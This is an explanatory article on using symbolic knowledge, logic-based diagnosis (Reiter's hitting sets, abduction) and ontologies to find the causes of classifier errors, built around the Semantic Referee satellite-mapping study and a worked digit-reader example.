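# Diagnosing the failures of AI systems with knowledge representation and reasoning

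## What does it mean to diagnose an AI failure with symbolic knowledge?

Diagnosing an AI system's failure means working back from an error to the defects that could have caused it. Most current AI systems contain at least one learned model, which is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour its developers fitted to data instead of writing it by hand. Nobody wrote down the steps such a model follows, so developers can't find the mistake by reading them. One line of research tries to make up for this with knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of AI in which people write knowledge as explicit statements and a program draws conclusions from them. This knowledge is called symbolic because the statements are built from symbols with agreed meanings, such as "road" or "is next to".

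In *Semantic Referee*, Alirezaie, Längkvist and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to label every pixel in satellite images of Stockholm and Boden, Sweden, as vegetation, road, building, water or railroad. The network sometimes labelled stretches of road shaded by buildings as water.

The label is plainly wrong, but the error could have several causes. The photographs record only red, green and blue light, and a shaded road looks much like water in those colours, so perhaps the network needed some other input, such as height. Perhaps the colours do differ subtly and the network was too simple to detect the difference. Or perhaps the training photographs contained too few shaded roads. Alirezaie and colleagues mention adding radar, laser or near-infrared measurements to address the first cause, and changing the network's architecture to give it more capacity to address the second.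 Each remedy assumes a different cause, and the label "water" alone is not enough to tell which cause is the right one.

The network is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For every pixel, it computes a probability for each of the five classes, and the map shows the most probable one. A pixel might get 0.55 for water, 0.35 for road and 0.10 for the other three classes combined, so the map shows water. Alirezaie and colleagues averaged these probabilities over each region and treated any region below 70% certainty as a likely mistake. Low certainty is a useful sign of a mistake, but it doesn't show what the mistake is, and a model can also be wrong with high certainty.

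### Errors, failures and faults

An error is a single wrong output from a learned model, such as one stretch of road labelled as water on a map. A failure occurs when one or more errors cause a system not to do what it was meant to do. For example, a route planner that relies on the map might send an ambulance the long way round a canal that does not exist. A fault is the defect in a component, its data or its inputs that produces an error. A diagnosis is a set of suspected faults that, if present, would explain what people observed.

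The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" come from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain in which a fault causes an error, and the error causes a failure if it reaches the user. It counts any bad internal state as an error, even one that never affects the output. A neural network seldom has an agreed correct internal state to compare with, so the output is usually the first place where anyone can tell that something is wrong.

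Papers use the three terms differently, so readers should check the definitions in each one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts definitions from the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. In that standard, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so the error comes before the fault.

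Some of the older analysis applies to learned models too, whichever terms one prefers. A fault can lie dormant until the right input activates it. For example, a network that handles shadows badly may do well on a photograph taken under cloud. One failure can also result from several faults. And a fault is, by definition, only the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. One can always ask what caused the cause (why did the training set lack shaded roads? who chose the photographs?), and the questioning has to end somewhere. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell write in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion." Where it stops depends on who is asking. A buyer of satellite images and a designer of neural networks could reasonably name different faults for the same mislabelled road.

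### Detecting, locating, explaining, repairing

People use "diagnosis" loosely for four tasks. Detecting means establishing that an output is wrong. Locating means finding the component responsible, which matters when a system has more than one. For example, if a second program groups the classifier's pixels into regions, either program may have caused a bad region. Explaining means saying why that component erred. Repairing means changing something so that the error stops.

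Repairing a failure and explaining it are separate tasks, and a developer can succeed at one without the other. A developer can retrain a network on twice as many photographs and find that it no longer reports water where there is none, yet still not know whether the new pictures supplied shaded roads or just more roads of every kind. In another case, the developer may know that height data would resolve the error but have no way to get it.

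Other fields routinely separate these jobs. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* distinguishes error detection, fault diagnosis, which identifies the location and type of the cause, and the maintenance that removes it. The cloud computing benchmark used in *RIVA* (2026) has separate tasks for deciding whether an incident has occurred, locating its cause, and identifying that cause. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and calls on software tools. They divide the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution. They warn that detection is harder than it looks, because an agent can finish building a piece of software without any visible trouble and still leave it full of bugs.

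Detection is the easiest of the four to score. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 regions and gets 100 of them wrong. A detector flags 80 regions as suspect, and 60 of those really are errors. Its precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 60/100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

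The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one case it is sure of. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because this detector judges 940 of the 1,000 regions correctly, but a useless detector that never flagged anything would still judge 900 correctly. None of these metrics measures whether anyone has found the cause of a failure.

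### Three places to look for a cause

The cause of a classifier's error may lie in its training data, in its input features or in the structure of the model.

Training data are the examples, with their answers, from which the model learned. Buildings covered 35.4% of the Stockholm training area but only 4.9% of the Boden one, so a network trained on Boden had much less chance to learn what buildings look like. Input features are the information the model receives about each case. A network that receives colours but not heights cannot use the fact that water lies flat and buildings do not. Structure is the model's form and the procedure that fits it to the data, which together limit the patterns the model can learn. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two conditions holds, however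 many correct examples it gets.

Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, gives a more exact version and proves that it covers every case. Behind any wrong prediction there is at least one of four things:

- a mislabeling error, meaning that a training example carries the wrong label;
- a boundary error, meaning that the model had not seen this object, and adding it to the training set with its correct label and retraining cures the mistake;
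- a representation error, meaning that no classifier the learner could produce from the given features gets all the examples right;
- a learner error, meaning that such a classifier exists but the training procedure does not settle on it.

Mislabeling and boundary errors are problems with the data, and learner errors are problems with the model. Representation errors can be either or both, because the features may be too poor or the model may be too simple for them.

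Meek also uses a small example to show why inspecting the data may not be enough. Two objects have the same feature values, but one is labelled 1 and the other 0, so no classifier built on those features can match both labels. The second label may be wrong, or both labels may be right and the model may lack a feature that separates the objects. The training set is the same in either case, so only someone who knows about the objects themselves can tell which explanation is correct.

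The same ambiguity occurs in much larger systems. Wang et al. (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, note that the same faulty reasoning in an agent may come from noisy or outdated documents from a database or from a hallucination by the language model.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining a failure

A common kind of tool for explaining a model's predictions colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the label. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, show how little this can help with a mistake. The coloured area covers the bird both when a classifier correctly identifies a Laysan albatross and when it wrongly labels a bird "frigatebird". The colouring partly explains why the classifier produced its label, but someone trying to fix the classifier wants to know why it produced that label instead of the right one.

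Philosophers and computer scientists call the second kind of question contrastive. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts Peter Lipton's condition that a good answer must cite a difference between what happened and what might have happened instead. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this condition in logic. In the version that starts from a single case, the answer to "why P but not Q?" consists of three formulas: θ, which is true of the actual case; θ′, its counterpart in an imagined case where Q is the outcome; and χ, the context the two cases share. Together θ and χ must guarantee P without Q, while θ′ and χ must guarantee Q without P. The method looks for the shortest such triple, breaking ties in favor of the largest shared context.

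A toy classifier labels dark, smooth regions as water and dark, rough regions as road. When a shadow hides the texture of the tarmac, the classifier labels the road as water. In the explanation of why it chose water and not road, θ is "smooth", θ′ is "not smooth" and χ is "dark". Darkness is part of the reason for the label, but it is background because it does not distinguish the two outcomes.

This is better than a coloured patch, but it is still not a diagnosis, because it only describes the toy classifier's decision boundary in terms of the classifier's own features. A person would first mention that a tall building beside the road blocks the sun, but the answer cannot include that fact because "building" and "sun" are not among the features. Explaining a failure also requires some idea of what the right output was, which has to come from a human label or knowledge about the world rather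 than from the model.

### Writing the knowledge down

One standard form of such knowledge is an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. OntoCity, the ontology Alirezaie and colleagues used, includes the statement that every railroad is a flat, man-made region. Building an ontology involves choosing conventions as well as recording facts. One example, from a passage that RealKM (2023) republished, is whether something that takes place at several venues counts as one event or many. Whoever builds an ontology of events has to choose an answer and apply it consistently.

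A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between entities, often organised by an ontology. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes the basic unit as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as ⟨Strandvägen, is located in, Stockholm⟩. The ontology would contain the general statement that streets lie in cities, while the graph would contain the fact about this particular street.

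A logical rule lets us draw a conclusion when its conditions hold. *Collaboratively boosting data-driven deep learning and knowledge-guided ontological reasoning for semantic segmentation* (2020), also about satellite images, has a rule that, roughly, relabels a suspect region as water if it is labeled "building" and water surrounds it. A constraint is a rule that correct outputs must satisfy, such as "no region is both road and water". As *Knowledge Graphs Meet Multi-Modal Learning* (2024) explains, a reasoning program can automatically check a set of statements for such logical conflicts.

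Knowledge in these forms could help a diagnosis by supplying facts that the model never used. For example, OntoCity defines a shadow as something that meets at least one raised region, and a building as raised. A program that finds a doubtful patch beside a building can therefore propose "shadow", even though the classifier has no such class. A city planner would also understand that label. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) uses similarly understandable terms for misclassified images, comparing them with logical rules for the correct class and reporting which concepts and relations are missing. People can also inspect the inference, and Baaj, Bouraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Synergies Between Machine Learning and Reasoning*, count this transparency as a main strength of knowledge representation over machine learning.

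Following the steps from "beside a building" to "shadow" confirms that the conclusion agrees with the ontology, but not that the shadow misled the network. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which people find believable, from a faithful one, which matches how the model reached its output, and warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful can lead to the wrong action. An explanation made of sensible statements about cities will nearly always be plausible, whether or not it is faithful.

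The knowledge may also be wrong. Someone has to encode it carefully in a formal language, and Baaj and colleagues cite the difficulty of doing so as a reason industry has been slow to adopt these methods. Even a carefully written constraint can be true in one place and false in another. Alirezaie and colleagues added the constraint that buildings never directly touch water because it held in the parts of Stockholm and Boden that they studied. In Venice, it would flag correct labels along the canals as errors. So when a program that applies the constraint finds a region labelled "building" touching a region labelled "water", the error could be in either label or in the constraint itself.

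## How does logic turn an error into a list of suspects?

When a region labelled "building" touches a region labelled "water", a constraint can show that something is wrong, but either label could be the error. Researchers in the 1980s faced the same problem with electronic circuits, where any of several parts could cause a wrong output. They assumed that every part worked, showed that this contradicted their observations, and then dropped as few of those assumptions as needed to remove the contradiction. This method is called consistency-based diagnosis, and *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defined it in general logical terms. "First principles" means that the method uses only the system's design and the observations, with no rules of thumb from past breakdowns.

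### Conflicts and diagnoses

Reiter's theory starts from a system description, a list of components and a set of observations. The description is a set of logical sentences about how the components connect and how they behave when they work. It uses a predicate AB, short for "abnormal", where AB(c) means that component c is faulty and ¬AB(c) means that it is not. For example, the description of a circuit would state that if x is an and-gate and ¬AB(x), then x outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The description need not specify what a broken gate does.

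Here is an invented example with readers of printed digits instead of gates. A form has four printed digits, and a separate reader program reports each one. The reports are left 3, right 5, total 9 and fourth 4. Every valid form satisfies two rules:

left + right = total

right + fourth = 10

The components are the four readers. The description contains the two rules about the printed digits and, for each reader, the sentence "if this reader is not abnormal, it reports the digit on the paper." If all four readers were working, the paper would show 3, 5, 9 and 4. But 3 + 5 is 8, not 9, and 5 + 4 is 9, not 10.

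A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. The sum rule gives the conflict {left, right, total}, and the rule about 10 gives {right, fourth}. In symbols, with SD for the system description and OBS for the observations, {c₁, …, cₖ} is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)} is inconsistent.

A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components such that the contradiction disappears when we assume only that the components outside Δ are working:

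SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ} is consistent.

"Minimal" means that no smaller set inside Δ would also remove the contradiction. Without that condition, "everything is broken" would always count as a diagnosis. In this example, 11 of the 16 possible sets of faulty readers remove the contradiction.

Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. The right reader belongs to both conflicts, so {right} is a diagnosis by itself. If the right reader is working, then the fourth reader must be faulty, and so must either the left reader or the total reader. That gives three diagnoses, each of which implies what the paper really shows:

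| Diagnosis | Printed digits (left, right, total, fourth) | Misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| {right} | 3, 6, 9, 4 | 6 as 5 |
| {left, fourth} | 4, 5, 9, 5 | 4 as 3, 5 as 4 |
| {total, fourth} | 3, 5, 8, 5 | 8 as 9, 5 as 4 |

A right digit of 6 satisfies both rules, so one fault is enough to explain the error. If the fourth reader had reported 6 instead of 4, the sum rule would still require a 6 on the right, but the other rule would require a 4. The left, total and fourth readers would then form a third conflict, so {right} would no longer be a diagnosis and every diagnosis would contain two readers.

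Conflicts of this combined kind can even come from an output that looks fine. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) use a circuit in which three multipliers, M1 to M3, feed two adders, A1 and A2. Both adders should output 12, but A1 gives 10 while A2 gives 12. The wrong output yields the conflict {A1, M1, M2}. Suppose that A1, A2, M1 and M3 all work. M1 and M3 each output 6, so M2 must have supplied 4 for A1 to give 10. A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3 and should also have given 10, but it gave 12. {A1, A2, M1, M3} is therefore also a conflict, which rules out M2 as the only fault.

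A program could find all diagnoses by testing every set of components, but the number of sets doubles with each added component. Reiter's method builds a tree instead. The program calls a theorem prover, which checks whether statements contradict each other, to find a conflict. Suppose the prover returns {right, fourth}. The program then makes a branch for each member. On the "right" branch, it finds no conflict among the other three readers, so {right} is a diagnosis. On the "fourth" branch, it finds the conflict {left, right, total} and branches again. It discards {fourth, right} without calling the prover, because that set contains {right}, and confirms {fourth, left} and {fourth, total} as diagnoses. The search takes five calls to the prover.

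Reiter also included a shortcut for trimming the tree when the prover returns a larger conflict than necessary. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that the shortcut could lose diagnoses, because the program might close one branch as a duplicate of another and later cut the other. Their corrected version lets a node have several parents, so the node stays in the tree as long as one parent does.

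### How likely is each diagnosis?

The logic by itself does not rank the three diagnoses. Reiter considers single faults more likely because one normally expects components to "fail independently". Suppose that each reader is faulty with probability 5%, whatever the others do. Then

P(only right is faulty) = 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0429

P(only left and fourth are faulty) = 0.05² × 0.95² ≈ 0.0023

The single fault is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely as either double fault, before we consider which wrong digits the readers reported. If a faulty reader is equally likely to report any of the nine wrong digits, and all valid forms are equally common, the extra misreading makes each double fault another nine times less likely, and the ratio rises to 171.

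But suppose that all four readers are copies of one neural network. One form in ten is faded, and the network misreads half the digits on faded forms and none on clear ones. Each reader still has an error rate of 5%. On a faded form, however, each of the 16 possible patterns of right and wrong readings has probability 1/16, and on a clear form all four readings are right. So {right} is no longer 19 times as likely a priori as {left, fourth}, and the two are now equally likely.

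Sharing a network can also make the double faults less likely. Both imply that the right and fourth digits are 5s, and that the network read one 5 correctly and the other as a 4. If the two 5s look the same, copies of one network should read them the same way. To weigh these effects, we need to know how often the copies go wrong together and on what kinds of input, which we can't learn from their separate error rates.

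The list of components may also be incomplete. All four readers depend on the same network, so perhaps it should be a fifth component. Both conflicts would then include it, and {network} would become another single-fault diagnosis. If the modeller leaves the network out, no diagnosis can include it. Reiter acknowledges that the theory needs a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about a small circuit, where letting the gates fail but not the wires is a modelling choice.

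The usual way to shorten a list of diagnoses is to take another measurement. Suppose someone checks the right-hand digit on the paper. If it is 6, only {right} remains. If it is 5, both double faults remain, and the fourth reader must be faulty because it is in both. If it is 4, which no diagnosis predicted, two new diagnoses appear: {left, right, fourth} and {right, total, fourth}. Reiter proved that any new diagnosis that arises this way consists of an old diagnosis whose prediction failed, plus additional components. De Kleer and Williams choose the next measurement by computing which one should leave the least uncertainty on average. If faults are independent, checking the total would be a poor choice, because {right} and {left, fourth} both predict a 9 there.

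### Reasoning from faults to symptoms

Consistency-based diagnosis can detect faults that nobody anticipated because it needs no model of each possible fault. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) emphasises this advantage. The drawback is that AB(right) only removes our reason for expecting a correct report, without explaining why the reader reported a 5.

Abductive diagnosis requires more. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, define an abductive explanation of an observation O, given a theory T, as a set of hypotheses H such that

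T ∪ H ⊨ O, and T ∪ H is consistent,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". The hypotheses have to imply the symptoms, and not just be compatible with them.

Bertossi's circuit shows the difference. An and-gate takes inputs a and b, and an or-gate combines the result with a third input, c. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the output should be 1, but it is 0. The consistency-based diagnosis is that the or-gate is abnormal. This doesn't imply an output of 0, because the description allows an abnormal gate to output anything. To derive the 0, Bertossi has to add a fault rule that the output is 0 if c is 1 and the or-gate is abnormal.

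For the digit readers, a fault rule might be that a reader misreads a 6 as a 5 and an 8 as a 9 when the digit's lower-left stroke has faded. The hypothesis that the form shows 3, 6, 9, 4 and the 6 has faded then implies all four reports. The rule could also explain why the total reader misread an 8 as a 9, but not why the fourth reader misread a 5 as a 4, so neither double fault has an abductive explanation. The answer is shorter and more informative than the consistency-based list, and someone can check it by looking at the paper. But it depends on the fault rules being complete, because this theory would still give fading as the cause if a staple hole had damaged the 6.

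The hypothesis is also useful for training. Kakas and Michael describe how abduction can turn a known high-level answer into labels for a neural network underneath it. Here, the two rules would give an unlabelled image the label "6", although that label would be wrong if the diagnosis were wrong. Researchers have also applied abduction to several vision models at once.

Medicine suits abduction because doctors know many diseases by their symptoms. Reggia, Nau and Wang, whose work Reiter discusses, described a medical problem by listing the disorders, the symptoms and which disorders can cause which symptoms. They defined an explanation as a smallest collection of disorders that covers every observed symptom. Peng and Reggia later developed this covering approach and added probabilities. Reiter objected to counting disorders, because choosing the smallest collection can exclude plausible alternatives.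 In the digit example, counting would keep {right} and drop both double faults, even if the readers were copies of one network. Reggia's group independently reached the same view and switched to collections from which no disorder can be removed without leaving a symptom uncovered.

In *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, Poole argues that the consistency-based and abductive approaches are equally powerful but need different knowledge. In Poole's example, a normal battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. Suppose two batteries in series give 1.4 volts together. Two normal batteries would give at least 2.4 volts, so the consistency-based diagnoses are that one battery or the other is abnormal. Abduction also uses fault models, in which a shorted battery gives 0 volts and a flat one gives between 0.3 and 1.2. It finds that either one battery is normal and the other shorted, or both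 are flat. The consistency-based list left out the second possibility because a single abnormal battery was enough to remove the contradiction.

The consistency-based approach can also include fault models, but then the description has to state that the list of faults is complete. Poole gives the example of a newly discovered fault, small batteries that give 0.5 to 0.8 volts. The abductive theory needs one more rule to cover it, while the consistency-based theory needs changes to every statement that took a voltage in that range to mean a flat battery. Poole's *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge* shows that, with suitable translations, the two approaches give the same answers to the same causal problem, so the choice depends mostly on what people know about the system and how they expect that knowledge to grow.

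The phrase "abductive explanation" has another meaning in work on classifiers. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) uses it for an explanation of why a model made a prediction. Such an explanation is typically a minimal set of input features that guarantees the prediction, and it involves no hypothesis about a fault.

### The cost of the search

Eiter and Gottlob (1995), in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction*, worked out how hard abduction is. For theories in ordinary propositional logic, deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. With 30 possible hypotheses there are about a billion sets to consider, and checking even one set can be hard, since it means proving that the set implies the symptoms and doesn't contradict the theory. If the theory consists only of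 simple if-then rules (Horn clauses), the checks become easy, but deciding whether an explanation exists is still NP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and Marques-Silva warns against concluding from them that large problems are hopeless. Modern programs for propositional logic routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. A diagnostician can also limit the search, because Reiter's tree finds all single faults before any double faults. The program can stop after the double faults if larger combinations seem too improbable. That cut-off is harder to justify when the components share a network.

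### When the component is a learned model

A circuit designer can write down what an and-gate should output for every input, but nobody can specify a digit reader's output in terms of pixels, which is why people train a network for the job. The sentence "it reports the digit on the paper" doesn't tell a program how to compute the right answer from the image. In the example, all the evidence came from the two rules that connect the outputs, so errors that happen to satisfy both rules go unnoticed. If the paper shows 3, 5, 8, 5 and the readers report 4, 5, 9, 5, both rules hold and the only diagnosis is the empty set.

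The rules may also be wrong. De Kleer and Williams observe that a troubleshooter assumes the model of the device is correct and looks for broken parts, whereas a scientist assumes nature is correct and looks for mistakes in the model. Someone who guessed the two rules from old forms can't be sure which assumption fits their case. One solution is to add the rules to the list of components, which raises the number of minimal diagnoses from three to seven. One of the seven is that all four readers are right and both rules are wrong.

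Some researchers use learned models in place of the missing specification. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses regression models trained on data, instead of explicit physical models, to check for a mismatch between expected and observed behaviour. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) uses a graph neural network, which works on linked items, to help find conflicts, then passes them to an exact solver for minimal hitting sets. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies the idea to statements in English. A language model checks whether a group of claims is consistent, and the program removes a small set of claims that includes at least one from every conflict it has found.

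Reiter's theorem still holds in such systems, but its guarantee depends on the quality of the conflicts. If a learned judge missed the conflict {right, fourth}, the digit example would have three single-fault diagnoses, {left}, {right} and {total}, and nothing would show that {right} is the best one. If the judge wrongly reported {left, total} as a conflict, {right} would no longer be a diagnosis, even if it were correct.

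Learned models also make "abnormal" harder to interpret. Poole distinguishes between calling a component "normal" because it always works correctly and calling it "normal" because it gave the correct answer in this case. Under the first meaning, practically every neural network is abnormal, so AB(right) is almost uninformative. Under the second, AB(right) means that this particular 5 is a misreading, which locates the error but doesn't identify the fault in the network that produced it.

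The choice of what "abnormal" means also affects which diagnoses are possible. If it means unreliable in general, the left and right readers can be the only abnormal ones, because the left reader may have got its digit right this time. If it means wrong in this case, they can't be, because a total of 9 and a fourth digit of 4 mean that the right digit must be 6 and the left digit must be 3, which is what the left reader reported.

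In *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Abreu and van Gemund describe a compromise for intermittent faults, in which each component has a number g, the probability that it behaves correctly even though it is faulty. Suppose a reader is faulty with probability 50%, a faulty reader has g = 0.9, and a healthy one is always right. One correct answer lowers the probability of a fault only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. If faulty readers always failed, the same answer would rule out a fault. Abreu and van Gemund note that g is usually unknown beforehand and that a poor estimate can make the diagnosis less accurate. A single g is also too crude for a neural network, which may be almost perfect on clear digits and unreliable on faded 6s.

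A more detailed option is to describe several ways a component can behave. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, de Kleer and Williams give components correct and faulty modes, each with a probability, and their method can still identify a faulty component when nobody knows how it fails. One mode of a digit reader might be "takes faded 6s for 5s". But someone has to find that pattern in the network's errors before they can write it down. The mode also describes what the digit reader does wrong without explaining why, so the diagnosis is right whether the cause lies in the training data, the input features or the network's structure.

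## How can an ontology explain a classifier's mistakes?

Someone has to find a pattern in the network's errors, such as mistaking faded 6s for 5s, before a description of it can go into a diagnostic program. Alirezaie, Längkvist, Sioutis and Loutfi tried to automate the search for such patterns in satellite maps. Their program, the semantic referee, collects the regions that a classifier has probably mislabelled, works out where those regions tend to lie, and looks for a matching concept in OntoCity, the ontology of cities.

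An early paper by Alirezaie, Längkvist and colleagues, *A Symbolic Approach for Explaining Errors in Image Classification Tasks* (2018), only produced explanations. Their 2019 journal paper, *Semantic Referee*, added a second stage that uses the explanation to retrain the classifier. In a 2020 book chapter, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Methods to Explain Errors in Machine Learning*, Alirezaie, Längkvist and Loutfi wrote that learning methods improve in this way "by taking into account causal relationships behind errors". The classifiers did improve, but it is much less certain that the program found the causes of their errors.

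### What the suspect regions have in common

The classifier is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into coarse features and then expands them into a label for every pixel. Alirezaie and colleagues trained one U-Net on half of a two-by-four-kilometre area of Stockholm and another on half of an equally large area of Boden, and kept the other halves for testing. A separate program cut each half into about 30,000 small regions. The researchers gave each region the most common label among its pixels and treated regions below 70% certainty as possible misclassifications.

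The 2018 version used a second network to choose its suspects. This network was trained to reproduce correct label maps, and so learned how roads, buildings and water usually fit together. It was then given the classifier's map, and the regions it reproduced worst became the suspects. The 70% threshold can't catch a mistake that the classifier made with high certainty, as the journal's guest editors pointed out when they reviewed a draft by Alirezaie and colleagues. The 2018 method could in principle catch such a mistake.

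The next step describes how each suspect lies in relation to its neighbours. For this, Alirezaie and colleagues used the Region Connection Calculus, or RCC-8, a set of eight relations of which exactly one holds between any two regions:

- disconnected: the regions share no point, like two houses on opposite sides of a street;
- externally connected: they touch only at their edges, like a house and the pavement along its wall;
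- partially overlapping: they share some area but each also extends beyond the other, like a bridge and the river under it;
- equal: they cover the same area;
- tangential proper part: one lies inside the other and touches its edge, like a playground in the corner of a park;
- non-tangential proper part: one lies inside the other without touching its edge, like a pond in the middle of the park;
- the inverses of the last two, which describe the park's relation to the playground and to the pond.

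These relations involve no distances or angles, so a person can state a rule about them without measuring anything. In *Mereotopological Correction of Segmentation Errors in Histological Imaging*, Randell, Galton and colleagues had already used such relations to correct computer-drawn outlines in images of tissue. A typical rule in the paper is that a nucleus must lie inside its cell.

The semantic referee computes the relation between each suspect and the labelled regions around it. It then counts N(q, t), the number of suspects that stand in relation q to a region labelled t, and picks the pair (Q, T) with the highest count. In the Stockholm test area, 136 suspects touched a building, 59 touched a road, 11 touched water, and only three partially overlapped a building. The program therefore picked "externally connected" and "building". It queried OntoCity for the kinds of thing that touch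 at least one building, and the answer was "shadow".

Alirezaie and colleagues then looked at the photographs and found cases that fit. Besides the shaded roads labelled "water", they found dark patches beside buildings labelled "railroad". One road appeared on the map as several pieces because the shaded stretches between them had a different label. Streets often run beside buildings and lie in their shadows, which could explain why roads came second in the count.

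### Why "shadow" is a hypothesis

The answer looks like a deduction from the ontology, but the axioms show otherwise. OntoCity uses description logic, in which A ⊑ B means that every A is a B, and ∃r.C means "has relation r to at least one C". Leaving out prefixes, the relevant axioms are:

Building ⊑ NonFlatRegion

externallyConnected ⊑ intersects

Shadow ⊑ ∃intersects.NonFlatRegion

The first two imply that anything that touches a building also meets a raised region:

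∃externallyConnected.Building ⊑ ∃intersects.NonFlatRegion

The third axiom gives shadows the same general description, so "shadow" and "touches a building" are both special cases of "meets something raised". We can't infer from this whether something that touches a building is a shadow. For example, a lawn beside an office block also meets something raised, but it isn't a shadow.

In the 2018 paper, Alirezaie and colleagues list "shadow" as the direct superclass of the query. Taken literally, that would make everything that touches a building a shadow, including an adjoining street. They had extended Pellet, an existing reasoning program for ontologies, to filter concepts by their spatial constraints. The extended program finds a concept whose description resembles the query once both are made general enough. This can be a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but it lacks the guarantee of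 a logical proof.

OntoCity even contains evidence for other answers. One of its rules for Stockholm and Boden is that every building touches at least one road or vegetation area, so the query could just as well have suggested that the suspects were ordinary roads and lawns.

We could call the answer an abductive explanation, but only of a weaker observation. The axioms imply that a shadow meets something raised, but not that it touches a building. They also don't imply that a classifier will label the shadow as water. For that, we'd need a further statement that shaded tarmac and water have similar colours in these photographs. A human reader supplies that statement, and it is the part that explains the mistake.

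Reviewers noticed this gap in the first version that Alirezaie, Längkvist and colleagues submitted, *Improving Image Classification for Geospatial Data using a Semantic Referee*. The journal has published the reviews, and in one of them Derek Doran wrote that the program describes the error and leaves the analyst to work out why it happened. Michael Cochez and Md. Rezaul Karim also thought people were doing all the explaining. The final paper mostly calls this step "semantic augmentation" of errors, and Doran was satisfied with the change. The 2020 chapter returned to the stronger wording, with "explain" in its title.

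### Boden and the local rules

In Boden, the program mainly found contradictions. Suspect regions touched buildings in 164 cases, 67 of which broke one of OntoCity's constraints. The program inferred that the other 97 were shadows. It also found 118 suspect regions, mostly roads, inside buildings, and 93 cases in which a railroad touched something the constraints don't allow it to touch.

As with a building that touches water, either label could be wrong, or the rule could be wrong, since a real building can enclose a courtyard with a driveway in it. The program could also have drawn the regions badly.

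Alirezaie and colleagues separate general knowledge about cities from rules for a particular place. They added seven local rules because the rules held in both study areas. Besides the rules about water and about roads or vegetation, the seven include rules that buildings do not touch railroads, that roads and buildings do not contain each other, and that railroads do not touch water. All of these have exceptions elsewhere, such as a station built against the tracks or a line along a harbour. One of OntoCity's general rules also has exceptions. It allows railroads to meet only dirt, vegetation or ground, so a level crossing would count as an error unless the road counts as ground.

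Translating a rule into logic can also change it. One rule, in English, is that buildings do not contain roads, but the formula printed with it excludes only roads that touch the building's edge from the inside. None of the 118 roads and other regions inside Boden's buildings touched the building's edge, so the English rule excludes the roads among them but the printed formula does not.

Local rules can also lead the program to explain an error that the classifier didn't make. In Venice, the rule about water would flag correct labels along the canals, and because the canals touch buildings, the program would then suggest "shadow" as the cause. *Neuro-Symbolic Spatio-Temporal Reasoning* (Lee, Sioutis and colleagues, 2022), a chapter that two of the referee's designers helped to write, acknowledges that the program would "invariably claim" shadow in such a place. The chapter calls it a major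 shortcoming that the method assumes its knowledge is accurate and consistent, and argues that the program should be able to revise its rules as well as the classifier's labels.

### Retraining the classifier

Alirezaie and colleagues did not let the program overwrite labels, partly because it may offer several candidates for one region. Instead, they gave its conclusions to the classifier as extra input. A colour photograph has three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. They added three more grids of the same size:

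| Channel | Values for each pixel |
|---|---|
| Shadow | −1 for not shadow, 0 for no opinion, 1 for shadow |
| Height | −1 for uncertain, 0 for low, 1 for medium, 2 for high |
| Inconsistency | 0 for no opinion, 1 for a suspect region that breaks a constraint |

All three channels contain only zeros in the first round. The classifier trains and labels the map, the program fills in the channels from that map, and the classifier trains again on all six channels. The cycle repeats until accuracy stops improving on images set aside for that purpose. At test time, the map goes through the same number of rounds.

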